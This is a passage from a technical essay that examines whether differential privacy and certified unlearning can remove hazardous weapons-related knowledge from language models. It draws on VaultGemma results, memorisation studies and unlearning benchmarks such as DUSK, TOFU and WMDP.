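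In principle, the developer could lower ε until the group guarantee means something. To bring kε down to 1 for 1,270 sequences, ε would have to be about 0.0008. The ceiling for the 1% fact would then be about 2.7%. Vadhan says the definition becomes useless when ε is below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Below that point, kε is less than 1 even for the whole dataset, so the result would be nearly the same if every record were missing. With 12.7 billion sequences, an ε of 0.0008 is ten million times higher than this threshold.

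However, lowering ε from 2 to 0.0008 would require about 2,500 times as much noise, because noise is inversely proportional to ε in the simplest formula for Gaussian noise, which Al Mahmud and colleagues give. The same limit would apply to every other fact with 1,270 or fewer supporting sequences, such as the treatment for a rare disease.

### A subject as one record

The alternative is to change what counts as a record. *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that did this for people, training language models with a guarantee for each user instead of each example. To do the same for subjects, a developer could sort the training data by subject, add up the gradients of all the examples on each subject, clip each total to length C, and add noise. Removing everything on weapons would then count as removing one record, and at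 ε = 2 the 7.4% ceiling would apply again, however many documents covered the subject.

But differential privacy protects all records equally, so it would also protect all subjects equally. Suppose a model trained without medical texts would correctly answer 1% of the time a medical question that only those texts help with. If it were trained with them, it could answer correctly at most 7.4% of the time, the same ceiling as for the weapons question. The same limit would apply to similar questions about tax law, plumbing and Lithuanian grammar.

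The model could still learn what many subjects have in common, such as ordinary English and arithmetic, but this can include knowledge useful for weapons. Suppose that medicine, brewing and agriculture all use some laboratory method, and that a model trained without any texts on weapons would explain it correctly 60% of the time. Adding those texts could then raise the rate to at most about 95%, and even a perfect guarantee of ε = 0 would keep it at 60%. This kind of training would therefore leave dangerous knowledge that several subjects share, while suppressing harmless specialist knowledge.

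Treating each subject as one record would also leave far fewer records to outweigh the noise. VaultGemma's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.61C in each of roughly a billion weights, where C is the maximum length of a clipped gradient, so its total length is about 0.61C × √1,000,000,000, or 19,000C. An average batch has about 518,000 sequences, whose clipped gradients could add up to 518,000C if they all pointed the same way. The gradients from a thousand subjects could add up to at most 1,000C, far less than the noise. Some of the noise cancels out over many training steps, but the signal at each step would be much weaker relative to the noise.

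Sorting the data by subject is also a problem, because a toxicology paper can belong to both medicine and weapons. If the developer files it only under medicine, the guarantee for the weapons subject doesn't cover it. If the developer files it under both, removing the paper changes two records, and the paper's guarantee weakens from ε to 2ε.

### Protecting only hazardous records

The developer could avoid suppressing medicine by protecting hazardous records alone. Two datasets would then be neighbours only if adding one hazardous record to one of them produced the other. The model could learn normally from harmless records because the definition would not limit their influence.

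The simplest way to meet this requirement is to delete every hazardous record and train on the rest. Two datasets that differ only in their hazardous records become identical after the deletion, so training on either gives the same distribution of models. The guarantee therefore holds with ε = 0 and δ = 0. Since k × 0 = 0, it holds for any number of hazardous records, including the full subject set.

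This guarantee is perfect and requires no clipping or noise. All the protection comes from identifying the hazardous records and leaving them out, which developers call data filtering. If the developer mistakes a hazardous paper for a harmless one, the definition treats it as harmless and the guarantee does not apply to it. This approach therefore loses a major advantage of ordinary differential privacy, which protects records without anyone having to find the dangerous ones.

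A developer could instead keep the hazardous records and train on them with noise. For a subject covered by k records, the privacy bound would again be kε, so the guarantee would be much weaker than exclusion provides. The developer might accept that to let the model learn something from those records, which makes more sense for dual-use material than for instructions useful only for building a weapon.

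### One-sided differential privacy

Exclusion meets the requirement because the neighbours differ by adding or removing a hazardous record. It can fail under a different neighbour relation, as Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues (2017) show in *One-sided Differential Privacy*. They describe a building whose sensors track people, where only the smokers' lounge is sensitive. If the system withholds only the records from the lounge and Alice finds no record of Bob, she knows that he is there. Doudalis and colleagues call this an exclusion attack.

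One-sided differential privacy protects only sensitive records. A dataset's neighbours are those produced by replacing one sensitive record with any other record, sensitive or not. The relation is not symmetric, because a dataset without sensitive records has no neighbours but can be a neighbour of others. Withholding all sensitive records does not satisfy this definition. If Bob's record is sensitive when he is in the lounge but not when he is in the library, the probability that it is missing is one in the first case and zero in the second, and no finite ε allows that difference.

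Doudalis and colleagues solve this by also withholding some harmless records. Their algorithm drops every sensitive record and releases each harmless one with probability 1 − e^(−ε). Bob's record is therefore missing with probability e^(−ε) if he is in the library and with probability 1 if he is in the lounge, and these probabilities differ by a factor of exactly e^ε. At ε = 1 the algorithm releases about 63% of the harmless records, and at ε = 0.1 about 9.5%.

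The test used nine months of Wi-Fi records from a building at the University of California, Irvine, and the task was to distinguish people who worked there from visitors. A classifier trained on the released sample did about as well as one trained on every harmless record. A classifier trained with ordinary differential privacy on all the data did little better than guessing.

For hazardous knowledge, this adds little to ordinary exclusion. Both leave out all the sensitive records, and the algorithm's random gaps only hide that a particular record was sensitive. Bob may want to keep his visit to the lounge secret, but a developer has no obvious reason to hide that it leaves out papers on weapons.

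Doudalis and colleagues point out a more relevant limitation of the definition. If someone can reach a harmless location only by passing through sensitive ones, a record of them at the harmless location reveals their route. Similarly, a model could work out what the excluded documents contained by combining information from harmless ones.

### Selective differential privacy

Shi and colleagues divide the text more finely, using a rule called a policy function to separate sensitive tokens from harmless ones within each record. Two datasets are neighbours if you can turn one into the other by replacing a record with another whose sensitive tokens differ. In their example, replacing "My ID is 123" with "My ID is 456" produces a neighbouring dataset, but replacing "Hello there" with "Hi there" does not, because neither sentence contains anything sensitive.

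The method trains normally on the harmless tokens and uses clipping and noise for the sensitive ones. The models are recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. This summary can contain a sensitive token, so the method adds noise to it as well.

The gain was large when little of the text was sensitive. Shi and colleagues treated every digit in a collection of Wikipedia articles as sensitive, which covered 2.8% of the tokens. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model has when predicting the next word, so lower is better. Perplexity was 61 without privacy, 306 with ordinary differential privacy and 160 with the selective version, with both private versions at an ε of about 4.9. On simulated customer-service conversations, where 18.3% of the tokens were sensitive, the selective version reduced perplexity only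 from 11.8 to 10.4.

A simpler approach is to replace every sensitive token with a placeholder. This makes the two ID sentences identical, which gives perfect protection, just as deleting hazardous records does. But the formal definition also covers records whose sensitive tokens are in different positions, and the placeholders would reveal those positions. Masking therefore doesn't satisfy selective differential privacy in general.

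Masking also prevents the model from learning anything about the masked tokens. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model trained with noise instead might learn that an American social security number has three digits, then two, then four, without learning anyone's number. This suits personal data, because the pattern is harmless and the value is private. But with a hazardous procedure, the general pattern of the steps may help an attacker more than any single value.

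Both approaches also depend on the policy function finding what is sensitive. Shi and colleagues tested what happens when it fails by inserting the sentence "My ID is 341752" into the Wikipedia text ten times and making the policy function miss the number. As the models became better at predicting text, the number became easier to extract, whether the other digits were masked or noisy. In the middle range of accuracy, it was harder to extract from the model trained with noise, but they acknowledge that secrets the policy function misses may have no protection. A simple rule can recognise digits, but it takes expert judgement to recognise every passage that would help someone make a weapon, and a passage may be dangerous only in combination with others.

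## What differentially private language models know

The privacy parameters limit what a model can learn from a few sequences, but only tests can show how much it learns from the rest of its training data. The best model to test is VaultGemma, the billion-parameter model with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google released it in September 2025 after training it on web pages, code and scientific articles.

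This appears to be the largest released language model trained with differential privacy from the start. In June 2026, Sinha, one of its engineers, was still using it in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* to show that differential privacy works at production scale.

Google explains in its announcement of *VaultGemma* that the guarantee means the model "essentially does not know" a fact if only one training sequence contains information about it, but can generally provide the information if many sequences contain it.

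The claim about single sequences is slightly stronger than the guarantee, which would allow the chance of a right answer to rise from 1% to 7.4%. The claim about many sequences doesn't follow from the guarantee, because a procedure that learned nothing would also satisfy differential privacy. It is a claim about how well private training works, and Google's own test scores only partly support it.

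### Test scores

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. All scores come from the technical report *VaultGemma*.

| Test | Score from guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (trivia, no options given) | about 0% | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% |
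| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25% | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% |
| PIQA (everyday physical problems) | 50% | 68.00% | 77.37% | 70.51% |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from about five years earlier. VaultGemma has learned a good deal about the world, since it correctly answers about half of a set of school science questions, while guessing would get a quarter right. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set, it scored 26.45%, hardly better than guessing, while Gemma 3 scored 38.31%.

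The loss is largest for specific facts. VaultGemma's TriviaQA score is 28% of Gemma 3's. On ARC-Easy, its score is about 58% of Gemma 3's after subtracting from both the 25% that guessing would earn. Part of this difference may come from the format, because recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing it. Most trivia answers are on many web pages, so Google's statement that the model can generally provide such widely repeated facts seems overstated.

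Gemma 3 differs from VaultGemma in training data and design as well as in privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) therefore also compares VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which has the same mixture of training data as VaultGemma but twice as many parameters. Each model received the title of a Wikipedia article and wrote the article. Another language model then split the text into single claims and checked each one against the real article.

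On 250 randomly chosen articles, an average of 22.0% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 28.7% for Gemma 2 2B. On 231 science articles that Wikipedia's editors had created since 2020, the figures were 39.5% and 50.3%. Size probably doesn't explain the gap, because the smaller Gemma 3 1B got 50.4% on the science articles. VaultGemma did about as well on them as GPT-2, which got 39.1%, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on those articles and GPT-2's training ended before they existed.

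Private training causes this loss only when the model is first learning something. Ramesh and colleagues also took GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model originally trained without differential privacy, and trained it privately on new articles at ε = 8. On older articles it already knew, 30.6% of its claims were correct afterwards, up from 29.7%. A developer therefore can't remove a model's existing knowledge by adding private training at the end.

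### Memorised text

Google also tested whether VaultGemma could reproduce its training data. The team took about a million samples spread evenly across the training sources, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed errors in up to 10% of the text. Every other Gemma model in the comparison was trained without differential privacy and had memorised a detectable amount of its training data.

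Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), suspected that the samples were too easy. Most text in a random sample of the web appears only once, and language models almost never memorise such text even when trained without differential privacy. They ran a similar test on 14,460 sequences that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. They also required that the first 50 tokens of each sequence have only one continuation in the Pile, and that this continuation not simply repeat itself.

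VaultGemma completed 7.6% of these sequences exactly, or about 1,100 of them. Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model of VaultGemma's size, completed 10.7%. When Diwan and colleagues allowed five attempts with some randomness, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%.

The two studies are consistent because the privacy guarantee weakens with every copy of a text. One of the sequences that VaultGemma completed includes a hash, a string of random-looking characters that nobody could guess. With VaultGemma's privacy parameters, the formal guarantee gives almost no protection to such a string once more than a dozen sequences contain it, and a hash in a standard piece of web code may appear on a huge number of pages.

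The 7.6% figure is still a rough measure. Google hasn't published the training data, so Diwan and colleagues had to use the Pile as a stand-in. A sequence that occurs five times there may be much more or less common in VaultGemma's data. Larger models also memorise more, so some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B may come from size. Some of the sequences are boilerplate, such as template code for phone apps, and results on these are weak evidence of whether the model would recite an ordinary document that appeared five times.

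### How many examples a fact needs

Google doesn't say how many sequences count as "many". Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) measured how recall under private training depends on the number of supporting documents in *ContinuousBench*. They collected about 200,000 news articles published after Google trained its Gemma 3 models and wrote questions about the events in them. To estimate how many articles supported each answer, they gave a language model one candidate article at a time and counted those that changed its answer from wrong to right. They then trained Gemma 3 4B on the articles, with and without differential privacy.

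| Articles supporting the answer | Questions | Correct before training | After private training, ε = 10 | After private training, ε = 100 | After ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any number | 1,415 | 8.3% | 12.0% | 14.5% | 45.7% |
| 200 or more | 560 | 14.1% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 66.3% |
| 400 or more | 266 | 14.7% | 24.8% | 36.1% | 79.7% |
| 800 or more | 54 | 16.7% | 31.5% | 57.4% | 92.6% |

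Recall rose with the number of articles containing the answer, as Google's statement would suggest, but slowly. For answers in at least 800 articles, private training at ε = 10 raised recall by about 15 percentage points, while ordinary training raised it by 76. The gap comes from the noise and clipping used in private training. The privacy guarantee does not require such a gap, because it sets no practical limit for a group of 800 records.

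Liu and colleagues also invented a world of creatures called Geminon, with about 200 records supporting each fact they tested. The same model answered 1.1% of these questions correctly before training, 2.5% after private training at ε = 10, and 95.1% after ordinary training. The researchers suggest that clipping partly explains the gap. Names and numbers are hard to predict, so they produce long gradients, which clipping shortens the most. A privately trained model could still write new entries that resembled the originals in style and structure, but it lost most of the facts.

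They regard this as a defect in current methods. In their view, information in hundreds or thousands of independent records is population-level knowledge, and no reasonable setting of differential privacy should erase it. They also say researchers haven't agreed on the boundary between memorising individuals and learning population-level knowledge.

Models learned even less in smaller experiments. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of imaginary countries, and repeated each fact between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%. Without noise, a version of GPT-2 already trained on English text learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, and at ε = 13 or lower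 it learned none.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in the data used to fine-tune four language models. With ordinary training, two of the models revealed at least half of the details that appeared ten times. With private training at ε = 5, none of the four revealed any, even details that appeared 50 times. At 50 repetitions the group bound allows a factor of e²⁵⁰, so private training protected these details much better than it guarantees.

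### Why the threshold moves

These thresholds can't be carried over to VaultGemma, because the experiments had much more noise for each example in a batch. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how the performance of private models depends on computing power, data and the privacy parameters, and Google used this work to plan VaultGemma. The main quantity is the noise–batch ratio, the amount of noise divided by the number of examples in a batch. A larger batch adds more useful signal to each step, while the noise stays the same.

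In the GPT-2 experiment at ε = 13, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.7C, where C is the clipping threshold, and each batch had 64 examples. VaultGemma's noise had a standard deviation of about 0.61C, and its batches averaged 518,000 sequences. Relative to batch size, VaultGemma's noise was therefore about 9,000 times lower. Its ε was also lower, so someone comparing only the two values of ε would expect VaultGemma to have learned less.

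A rough calculation gives an idea of VaultGemma's own threshold. For the model to learn a fact, training must move its weights in some direction. The noise pushes the weights back and forth along this direction, and over 100,000 steps it typically adds up to 0.61C × √100,000, or about 194C. Training used each sequence about four times on average, and each use can push the weights by at most C. So about 48 sequences that all pushed in exactly this direction would match the noise.

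In practice, a fact usually takes up a sentence or two of a sequence, and most of the push goes towards learning other things. If a tenth of the push helped with the fact, the threshold would be about 480 sequences, and if a hundredth did, about 4,800. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because it ignores many details of training, including the learning rate and the way one fact can make another easier to learn. But it explains how a model can learn plenty of school science under a strict guarantee and still do badly at trivia.

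The same calculation shows that the threshold depends on more than ε. Google found that raising ε brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds computing power or data. For a given budget, the best private model is usually much smaller than the best ordinary one and trains on much larger batches. The scaling laws predicted VaultGemma's final training error to within 1%, and Google expects further research to narrow the gap with ordinary models. If the gap narrows, a later model could have the same privacy parameters as VaultGemma but contain far more knowledge, including about weapons.

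### Rare expertise

Private training clips every gradient to the same maximum length and adds the same noise whatever the text is about. Whether a model loses a piece of knowledge therefore depends on how rare and how hard to predict it is, but not on how dangerous it is. Researchers first noticed the effect of rarity as a fairness problem. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that private training reduces accuracy most for groups with few examples. The recent experiments show much the same effect for facts.

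Nobody appears to have published a hazardous-knowledge score for a privately trained language model. Google's model card for VaultGemma gives results on seven general tests, none of which resembles WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. A low score would be hard to interpret, because a model that barely beats guessing on harder school science would probably do badly on advanced virology too. Google also filtered the training data for safety and removed some sensitive material, which could lower the score for reasons unrelated to privacy.

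A better experiment would train two models on the same data, one with clipping and noise and one without, then compare them on hazardous and harmless questions whose answers have equal support in the data. The way clipping and noise work gives no reason to expect a bigger drop in accuracy on the hazardous questions, but this remains untested.

Even so, losing rare knowledge might be useful for safety. The basic chemistry of a weapon is in textbooks, but most people may be unable to make one because they lack practical details that only a few specialists have written down. If such details are rarer on average than the knowledge people need for legitimate work, private training would remove more of the harmful details than of the legitimate knowledge, and the developer wouldn't have to find the dangerous documents first.

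For the rarest details, though, private training may have little to remove. Its guarantee is strongest for details that appear in only one record, but a small model would mostly miss these anyway. Liu and colleagues included creature facts of this kind, and ordinary training on the real records raised accuracy on them from 0.9% to just 5.0%. Larger models memorise more, so a frontier model might learn many more such facts.

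Private training makes the most difference to facts that appear in a few hundred documents. Ordinary training captured nearly all the creature facts with about 200 supporting records, while private training missed nearly all of them. Much harmless expertise has about this much support, including the repair of uncommon machines, the grammar of small languages and the side effects of rarely used drugs. If 200 documents describe an unusual toxin and another 200 describe its antidote, a developer who uses private training to keep a model from learning about the toxin should expect it to miss the antidote too. Filtering could remove the toxin documents and keep the antidote documents, if someone could tell them apart.

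A developer also couldn't count on a dangerous document staying rare. People copy notorious material, quote it and argue about it, and each copy in the training data makes the material easier for a privately trained model to learn.

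## Deleting listed documents or removing a subject

Unlike private training, certified unlearning lets a developer target a subject by putting documents about it in the forget set. But the unlearned model must match one trained only on the remaining data, so it will still contain any knowledge of the subject that training on that data produces.

### The floor under a certified model

Write p for the probability that the retraining reference answers some question correctly, and q for the probability that the unlearned model does. With R as the set of models that answer correctly, one of the two inequalities that define certified unlearning becomes

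p ≤ e^ε · q + δ

and rearranging it gives a floor for q:

q ≥ e^(−ε)(p − δ)

If p is 90%, ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, q must be at least 81%. Applying the definition to wrong answers as well raises the minimum to 88.9%, as in the earlier example. A developer who kept training the model until it never answered correctly would lose the certificate.

A larger ε lowers the floor but weakens the certificate. Suppose the reference answers correctly 90% of the time and the developer wants to certify a model that does so 1% of the time. Then e^ε must be at least 90, so ε must be at least 4.5. At that setting, the definition would also accept a model that answers correctly 90% of the time when the reference does so only 1% of the time, so the certificate would no longer show that the developer had deleted anything.

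Keeping the upper bound but dropping the lower one would not help much either. This would allow deeper removal without requiring it, so a model that still answered correctly 90% of the time would pass.

### Fifty documents out of 5,000

Suppose 5,000 documents in a model's training data explain a hazardous procedure, and the model explains it correctly 90% of the time. The developer finds 50 of these documents and puts them in the forget set. The reference model still trains on the other 4,950.

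Losing 1% of the supporting documents should hardly matter. In the *ContinuousBench* experiments, ordinary training taught a model 92.6% of the answers that had at least 800 supporting articles. The reference model would therefore probably also explain the procedure about 90% of the time. If so, a certificate at ε = 0.1 would guarantee that the unlearned model explains it at least 88.9% of the time. Even if the developer had found 4,200 of the documents, the remaining 800 might be enough to teach the procedure.

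The deletion would still limit how often the model produces a detail that appears in one of the 50 documents and nowhere else. If the reference could produce that detail only 1% of the time, the unlearned model could produce it at most 1.1% of the time.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *DUSK* using 120 invented professors. They wrote five documents, each in its own style. Sixty of the professors appeared in all five, and each document had 12 more that appeared nowhere else. They trained one copy of Meta's Llama 3 8B on all five documents and another on all but the first. They also tried nine unlearning methods on the model trained on all five, and the table includes two of them. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced to remove hazardous knowledge, pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set in random directions. TAU raises the model's error on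 the passages it has memorised best, then subtracts from its weights the change that training on the forget set produces. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the wording of the model's answers matches that of the correct answers.

| Model | Facts only in the deleted document | Facts in all five documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on all five | 83.8 | 98.6 |
| Retrained without the first | 5.2 | 98.3 |
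| Unlearned with RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 |
| Unlearned with TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 |

Retraining removed nearly all the facts unique to the deleted document and almost none of the shared ones. None of the nine methods came close, because they all left too much of the unique knowledge and damaged the shared knowledge.

Jeung and colleagues count the loss of shared facts as damage, which makes sense if a newspaper has withdrawn an article about an earthquake that Wikipedia also describes. If the shared facts described a hazardous procedure, the ranking would reverse. TAU would look best, because it removed about two thirds of the shared knowledge, and the retrained model would fail almost completely.

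A model retrained without a text can still reproduce its exact wording. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and found about 152,000 passages that it could complete word for word. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. In experiments of this kind, the new model could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. The deleted passages they looked up had near-copies elsewhere in the data, which the search for exact matches had missed. When they instead deleted any text sharing five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%, and many of the remaining passages were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers warn that unlearning alone may not stop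 a model from producing a harmful sequence.

Image classifiers show the same effect. According to *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), classifiers retrained without the forget set still labelled 38% of its images correctly on CIFAR-100 and 63% on TinyImageNet. The paper's unlearning method reduced both figures to zero. Under a certificate at ε = 0.1, accuracy could not have fallen below about 35% on CIFAR-100 and 59% on TinyImageNet.

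### Two ways to divide the field

*Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024), an essay that predates the experiment on deleted passages, distinguishes two reasons for using unlearning, access revocation and model correction. In access revocation, someone takes back data they own and may need proof that the developer has complied. In model correction, the developer wants to fix something undesirable, such as dangerous knowledge, and Liu thinks an unlearning method can be useful for this without a formal guarantee.

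Many papers combine deleting listed documents with removing a subject. *KUDA* (2026), for example, presents a method for removing knowledge from language models, but its stated goal is to match a model retrained without a forget set, which it calls the "golden baseline". A method that reached this goal would leave the knowledge in place if other documents teach it. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) points out that the forget set is often only a partial proxy for the capabilities people want to remove.

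Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose to solve this by reserving "unlearning" for deleting listed data. They still require an exactly specified forget set and compare the result with a reference model retrained without it, but they allow measures of closeness besides the (ε, δ) inequalities. They also accept the floor this reference sets, writing that if a capability "is present in the reference, unlearning should not suppress it".

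They use other names for methods with other aims. Suppression lowers the probability of particular outputs, obfuscation scrambles the model's internal activations, and editing replaces one fact with another. Training a model to reply "I don't know" is refusal, which they regard as a form of alignment. A filter around an unchanged model is an inference-time intervention.

Yoon and colleagues say that a policy defines what these methods should remove, because the training data can't determine it. A company that wants its model to forget bomb-making must decide whether that means only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his books or discussion of their adaptations. Two companies with identical training data could reasonably choose differently.

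Deleting listed data can also require more than stopping a model from giving certain answers. Suppose a developer trained a model on mathematical solutions written by another company's model, without permission, and must now delete them. If the solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, and a model retrained without them would lack that improvement, the unlearned model must lose it too, rather than only failing on those particular problems.

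Triantafillou and colleagues instead call deleting listed data "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a subject, by analogy with training and learning. Training fits a model to particular examples, while learning means the model also does well on new examples of the same kind. They argue that unlearning should likewise extend beyond the examples in the forget set.

Let S_full be the full subject set for some behaviour or concept. The developer has a forget set F of representative examples from it. Their definition of unlearning is then

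U(A(D), D, F) ≈ A(D∖S_full), where F ⊆ S_full ⊆ D

The sign ≈ means that the two distributions of models are indistinguishable, by a measure that is deliberately left open. If the measure is the usual pair of inequalities with ε = 0.1, there is still a lower bound, but its value changes. Suppose a model trained without any of the 5,000 documents would explain the procedure 1% of the time. The unlearned model must then explain it between 0.9% and 1.1% of the time, even though the developer has found only 50 of them.

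They illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. The rest of the data has several circles but fewer stars. After untraining, the model still recognises the two deleted circles, because it can learn about circles from the remaining ones, but it no longer recognises the deleted star. After unlearning, it gets every circle and star wrong and every other shape right.

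The gap between untraining an example and unlearning its subject is widest for a privately trained model. Untraining a single example requires no change to the model, but unlearning its subject may require a large one, because a private model can contain extensive knowledge of a subject without depending on any one example of it.

The two goals coincide when the forget set contains the full subject set. They can also coincide if a few listed examples happen to have taught the model the whole concept. For this reason, Triantafillou and colleagues reject the simpler labels "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", which could describe either what the developer gives the method or what the model loses.

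Under their definition, an unlearning method must work out from a few examples what else belongs to the subject, which is difficult. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that even untraining can be impossible for a method that receives only the model and the forget set. In one of their examples, a simple learner sets a cutoff at the lowest positive example in its data. If someone deletes that example, the cutoff should move to the next lowest, but the model doesn't store where that is. Two datasets can therefore produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion.

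### Removing information and suppressing output

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and legal scholars, also distinguishes removal from suppression. Removal takes away the effect of particular training data on a model's weights, most reliably by retraining without that data. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, for example through further training or a filter on the model's answers.

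Filtering a model's outputs and retraining it without certain data cannot replace each other. Even with a good filter, a model may still contain everything the developer wanted to delete, and a retrained model may still produce what the developer wanted to prevent. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, is an example of the second problem. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs of the character, and the model could draw something that looked very like him.

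Bogen and colleagues think removing weapons knowledge works best when the dangerous material is a distinct item, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. More often, a model could combine facts that are harmless on their own or have legitimate uses. Someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high school chemistry course, but removing all high school chemistry would be excessive. A user can also put missing information into a prompt, or may need only one innocuous detail to complete a recipe they already have.

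They conclude that people often really want suppression, and that researchers hoping to influence policy should perhaps concentrate on it. That is reasonable for a company that runs its model on its own servers and can filter every answer. It is less helpful for a model with published weights, because whoever runs it decides whether to add a filter.

### Tests for one goal used for the other

A membership-inference test estimates whether a model was trained on a particular example, often from how confidently the model predicts it. These tests suit listed-data deletion because a researcher can run one on the forget set and check whether the unlearned model gives the same result as the retrained model.

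DUSK uses a score of this kind:

leakage = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) ÷ AUC_retrained

AUC measures how well the test separates the deleted document from new text about professors who don't appear in the model's training data. A score near zero means the unlearned and retrained models give similar results. The comparison with the retrained model is essential because even that model was trained on other text about the 60 shared professors, which overlaps with parts of the deleted document.

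*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that switching membership tests can change which of two unlearning methods seems closer to retraining.

A membership test can wrongly suggest that subject removal succeeded or that it failed. In the example with 5,000 documents, the test might find no sign that the model trained on the 50 deleted ones, although the model can still explain the procedure. Triantafillou and colleagues add that the same kind of test might succeed on other documents about the subject, which would be evidence that the model still has the knowledge. A model that had lost the procedure would probably predict the text of the 50 documents less accurately than the reference does, so the comparison would count successful removal as an error.

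Tests of a model's answers have the opposite weakness. A low score on questions about weapons is relevant to safety, but it can't show that a developer has deleted particular documents, because a model retrained without them might still answer well. Yoon and colleagues compare four widely used benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Comparison with a retrained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
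| TOFU (invented authors) | Right and wrong answers have similar relative probabilities to those in the retrained model | Yes |
| MUSE (withdrawn documents) | The model reproduces neither the text nor its facts, and a membership test finds no trace | Only for the membership test |
| RWKU (200 famous people) | The model fails questions and other probes about the person | No |
| WMDP (weapons-related knowledge) | The model answers fewer questions correctly | No |

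TOFU is designed to test the deletion of listed data, but Yoon and colleagues point out that some later papers use its questions without the retrained model and count wrong answers as success. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that the retrained model often correctly answers questions about authors it never trained on, including some whose answers would be hard to guess. A model that refused every question would therefore score better on the altered test than the retrained model, which the original benchmark treats as the ideal.

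WMDP has no list of documents to delete, so Yoon and colleagues say it measures how far a developer has suppressed a capability. A low score on it may be valuable, but a low score and a certificate of unlearning are not evidence for each other.

### Whether a subject has a retraining reference

Yoon et al. and Triantafillou et al. agree that the formal definition covers only the listed examples, that removing hazardous knowledge is a separate problem, and that researchers should say which problem they are working on and choose tests to match. Their disagreement about names matters because it reflects a disagreement about the target. For subject removal, Triantafillou et al. still use a retrained model as the reference and change only what is left out of its training. Yoon et al. leave the target to policy and do not expect retraining to define it.

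A reference gives a standard that doesn't depend on which questions a tester thinks to ask. It distinguishes a model that lacks knowledge from one that only refuses to answer, and it shows how much harmless knowledge a model would lose along with the subject.

One objection is that nobody can say exactly which documents belong in the full subject set. Bogen and colleagues make this point about retraining in general, since a narrow boundary leaves the knowledge in place and a wide one removes far too much. *RULE* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the full set of examples behind a piece of knowledge is "inherently unobservable and unbounded".

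This objection shows that a developer has to make a policy choice, but not that the reference is meaningless. If the developer writes the policy as a rule for sorting documents, such as "everything that describes how to make this toxin", the rule picks out a definite set, even if finding all its members is difficult. With that set as the forget set, the definition of Yoon and colleagues also applies, and the two groups want the same model.

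Deciding what to do is harder when no way of sorting the documents achieves what the policy calls for. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that general capabilities such as edge detection may have no natural subject set. The same is probably true of a chemist's ability to work out why a reaction failed, which someone making a weapon may need as much as the recipe.

Even a well-defined reference can be unsuitable. *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that filtering a dual-use concept out of the training data also removes its benign uses, so a developer might not want a model like the retrained one. The reference might also be too capable. Suppose a model trained without any of the 5,000 documents could work out the procedure from ordinary chemistry 40% of the time. A certificate at ε = 0.1 would then require the unlearned model to do so at least 36% of the time. The developer could lower that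 minimum by adding chemistry texts to the subject set, but the resulting model would have less chemistry knowledge.

Defining subject removal by retraining therefore suits knowledge that comes mainly from documents about the subject itself, such as an unusual synthesis route that only specialists have described. If the model can reconstruct the knowledge from other material, Yoon and colleagues' argument is stronger, because the developer must decide how much the model may know rather than infer this from a retrained model. Some researchers keep the formal approach but describe the unwanted subject as a probability distribution, so they don't need a complete list of documents.

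## Guarantees about whole distributions of data

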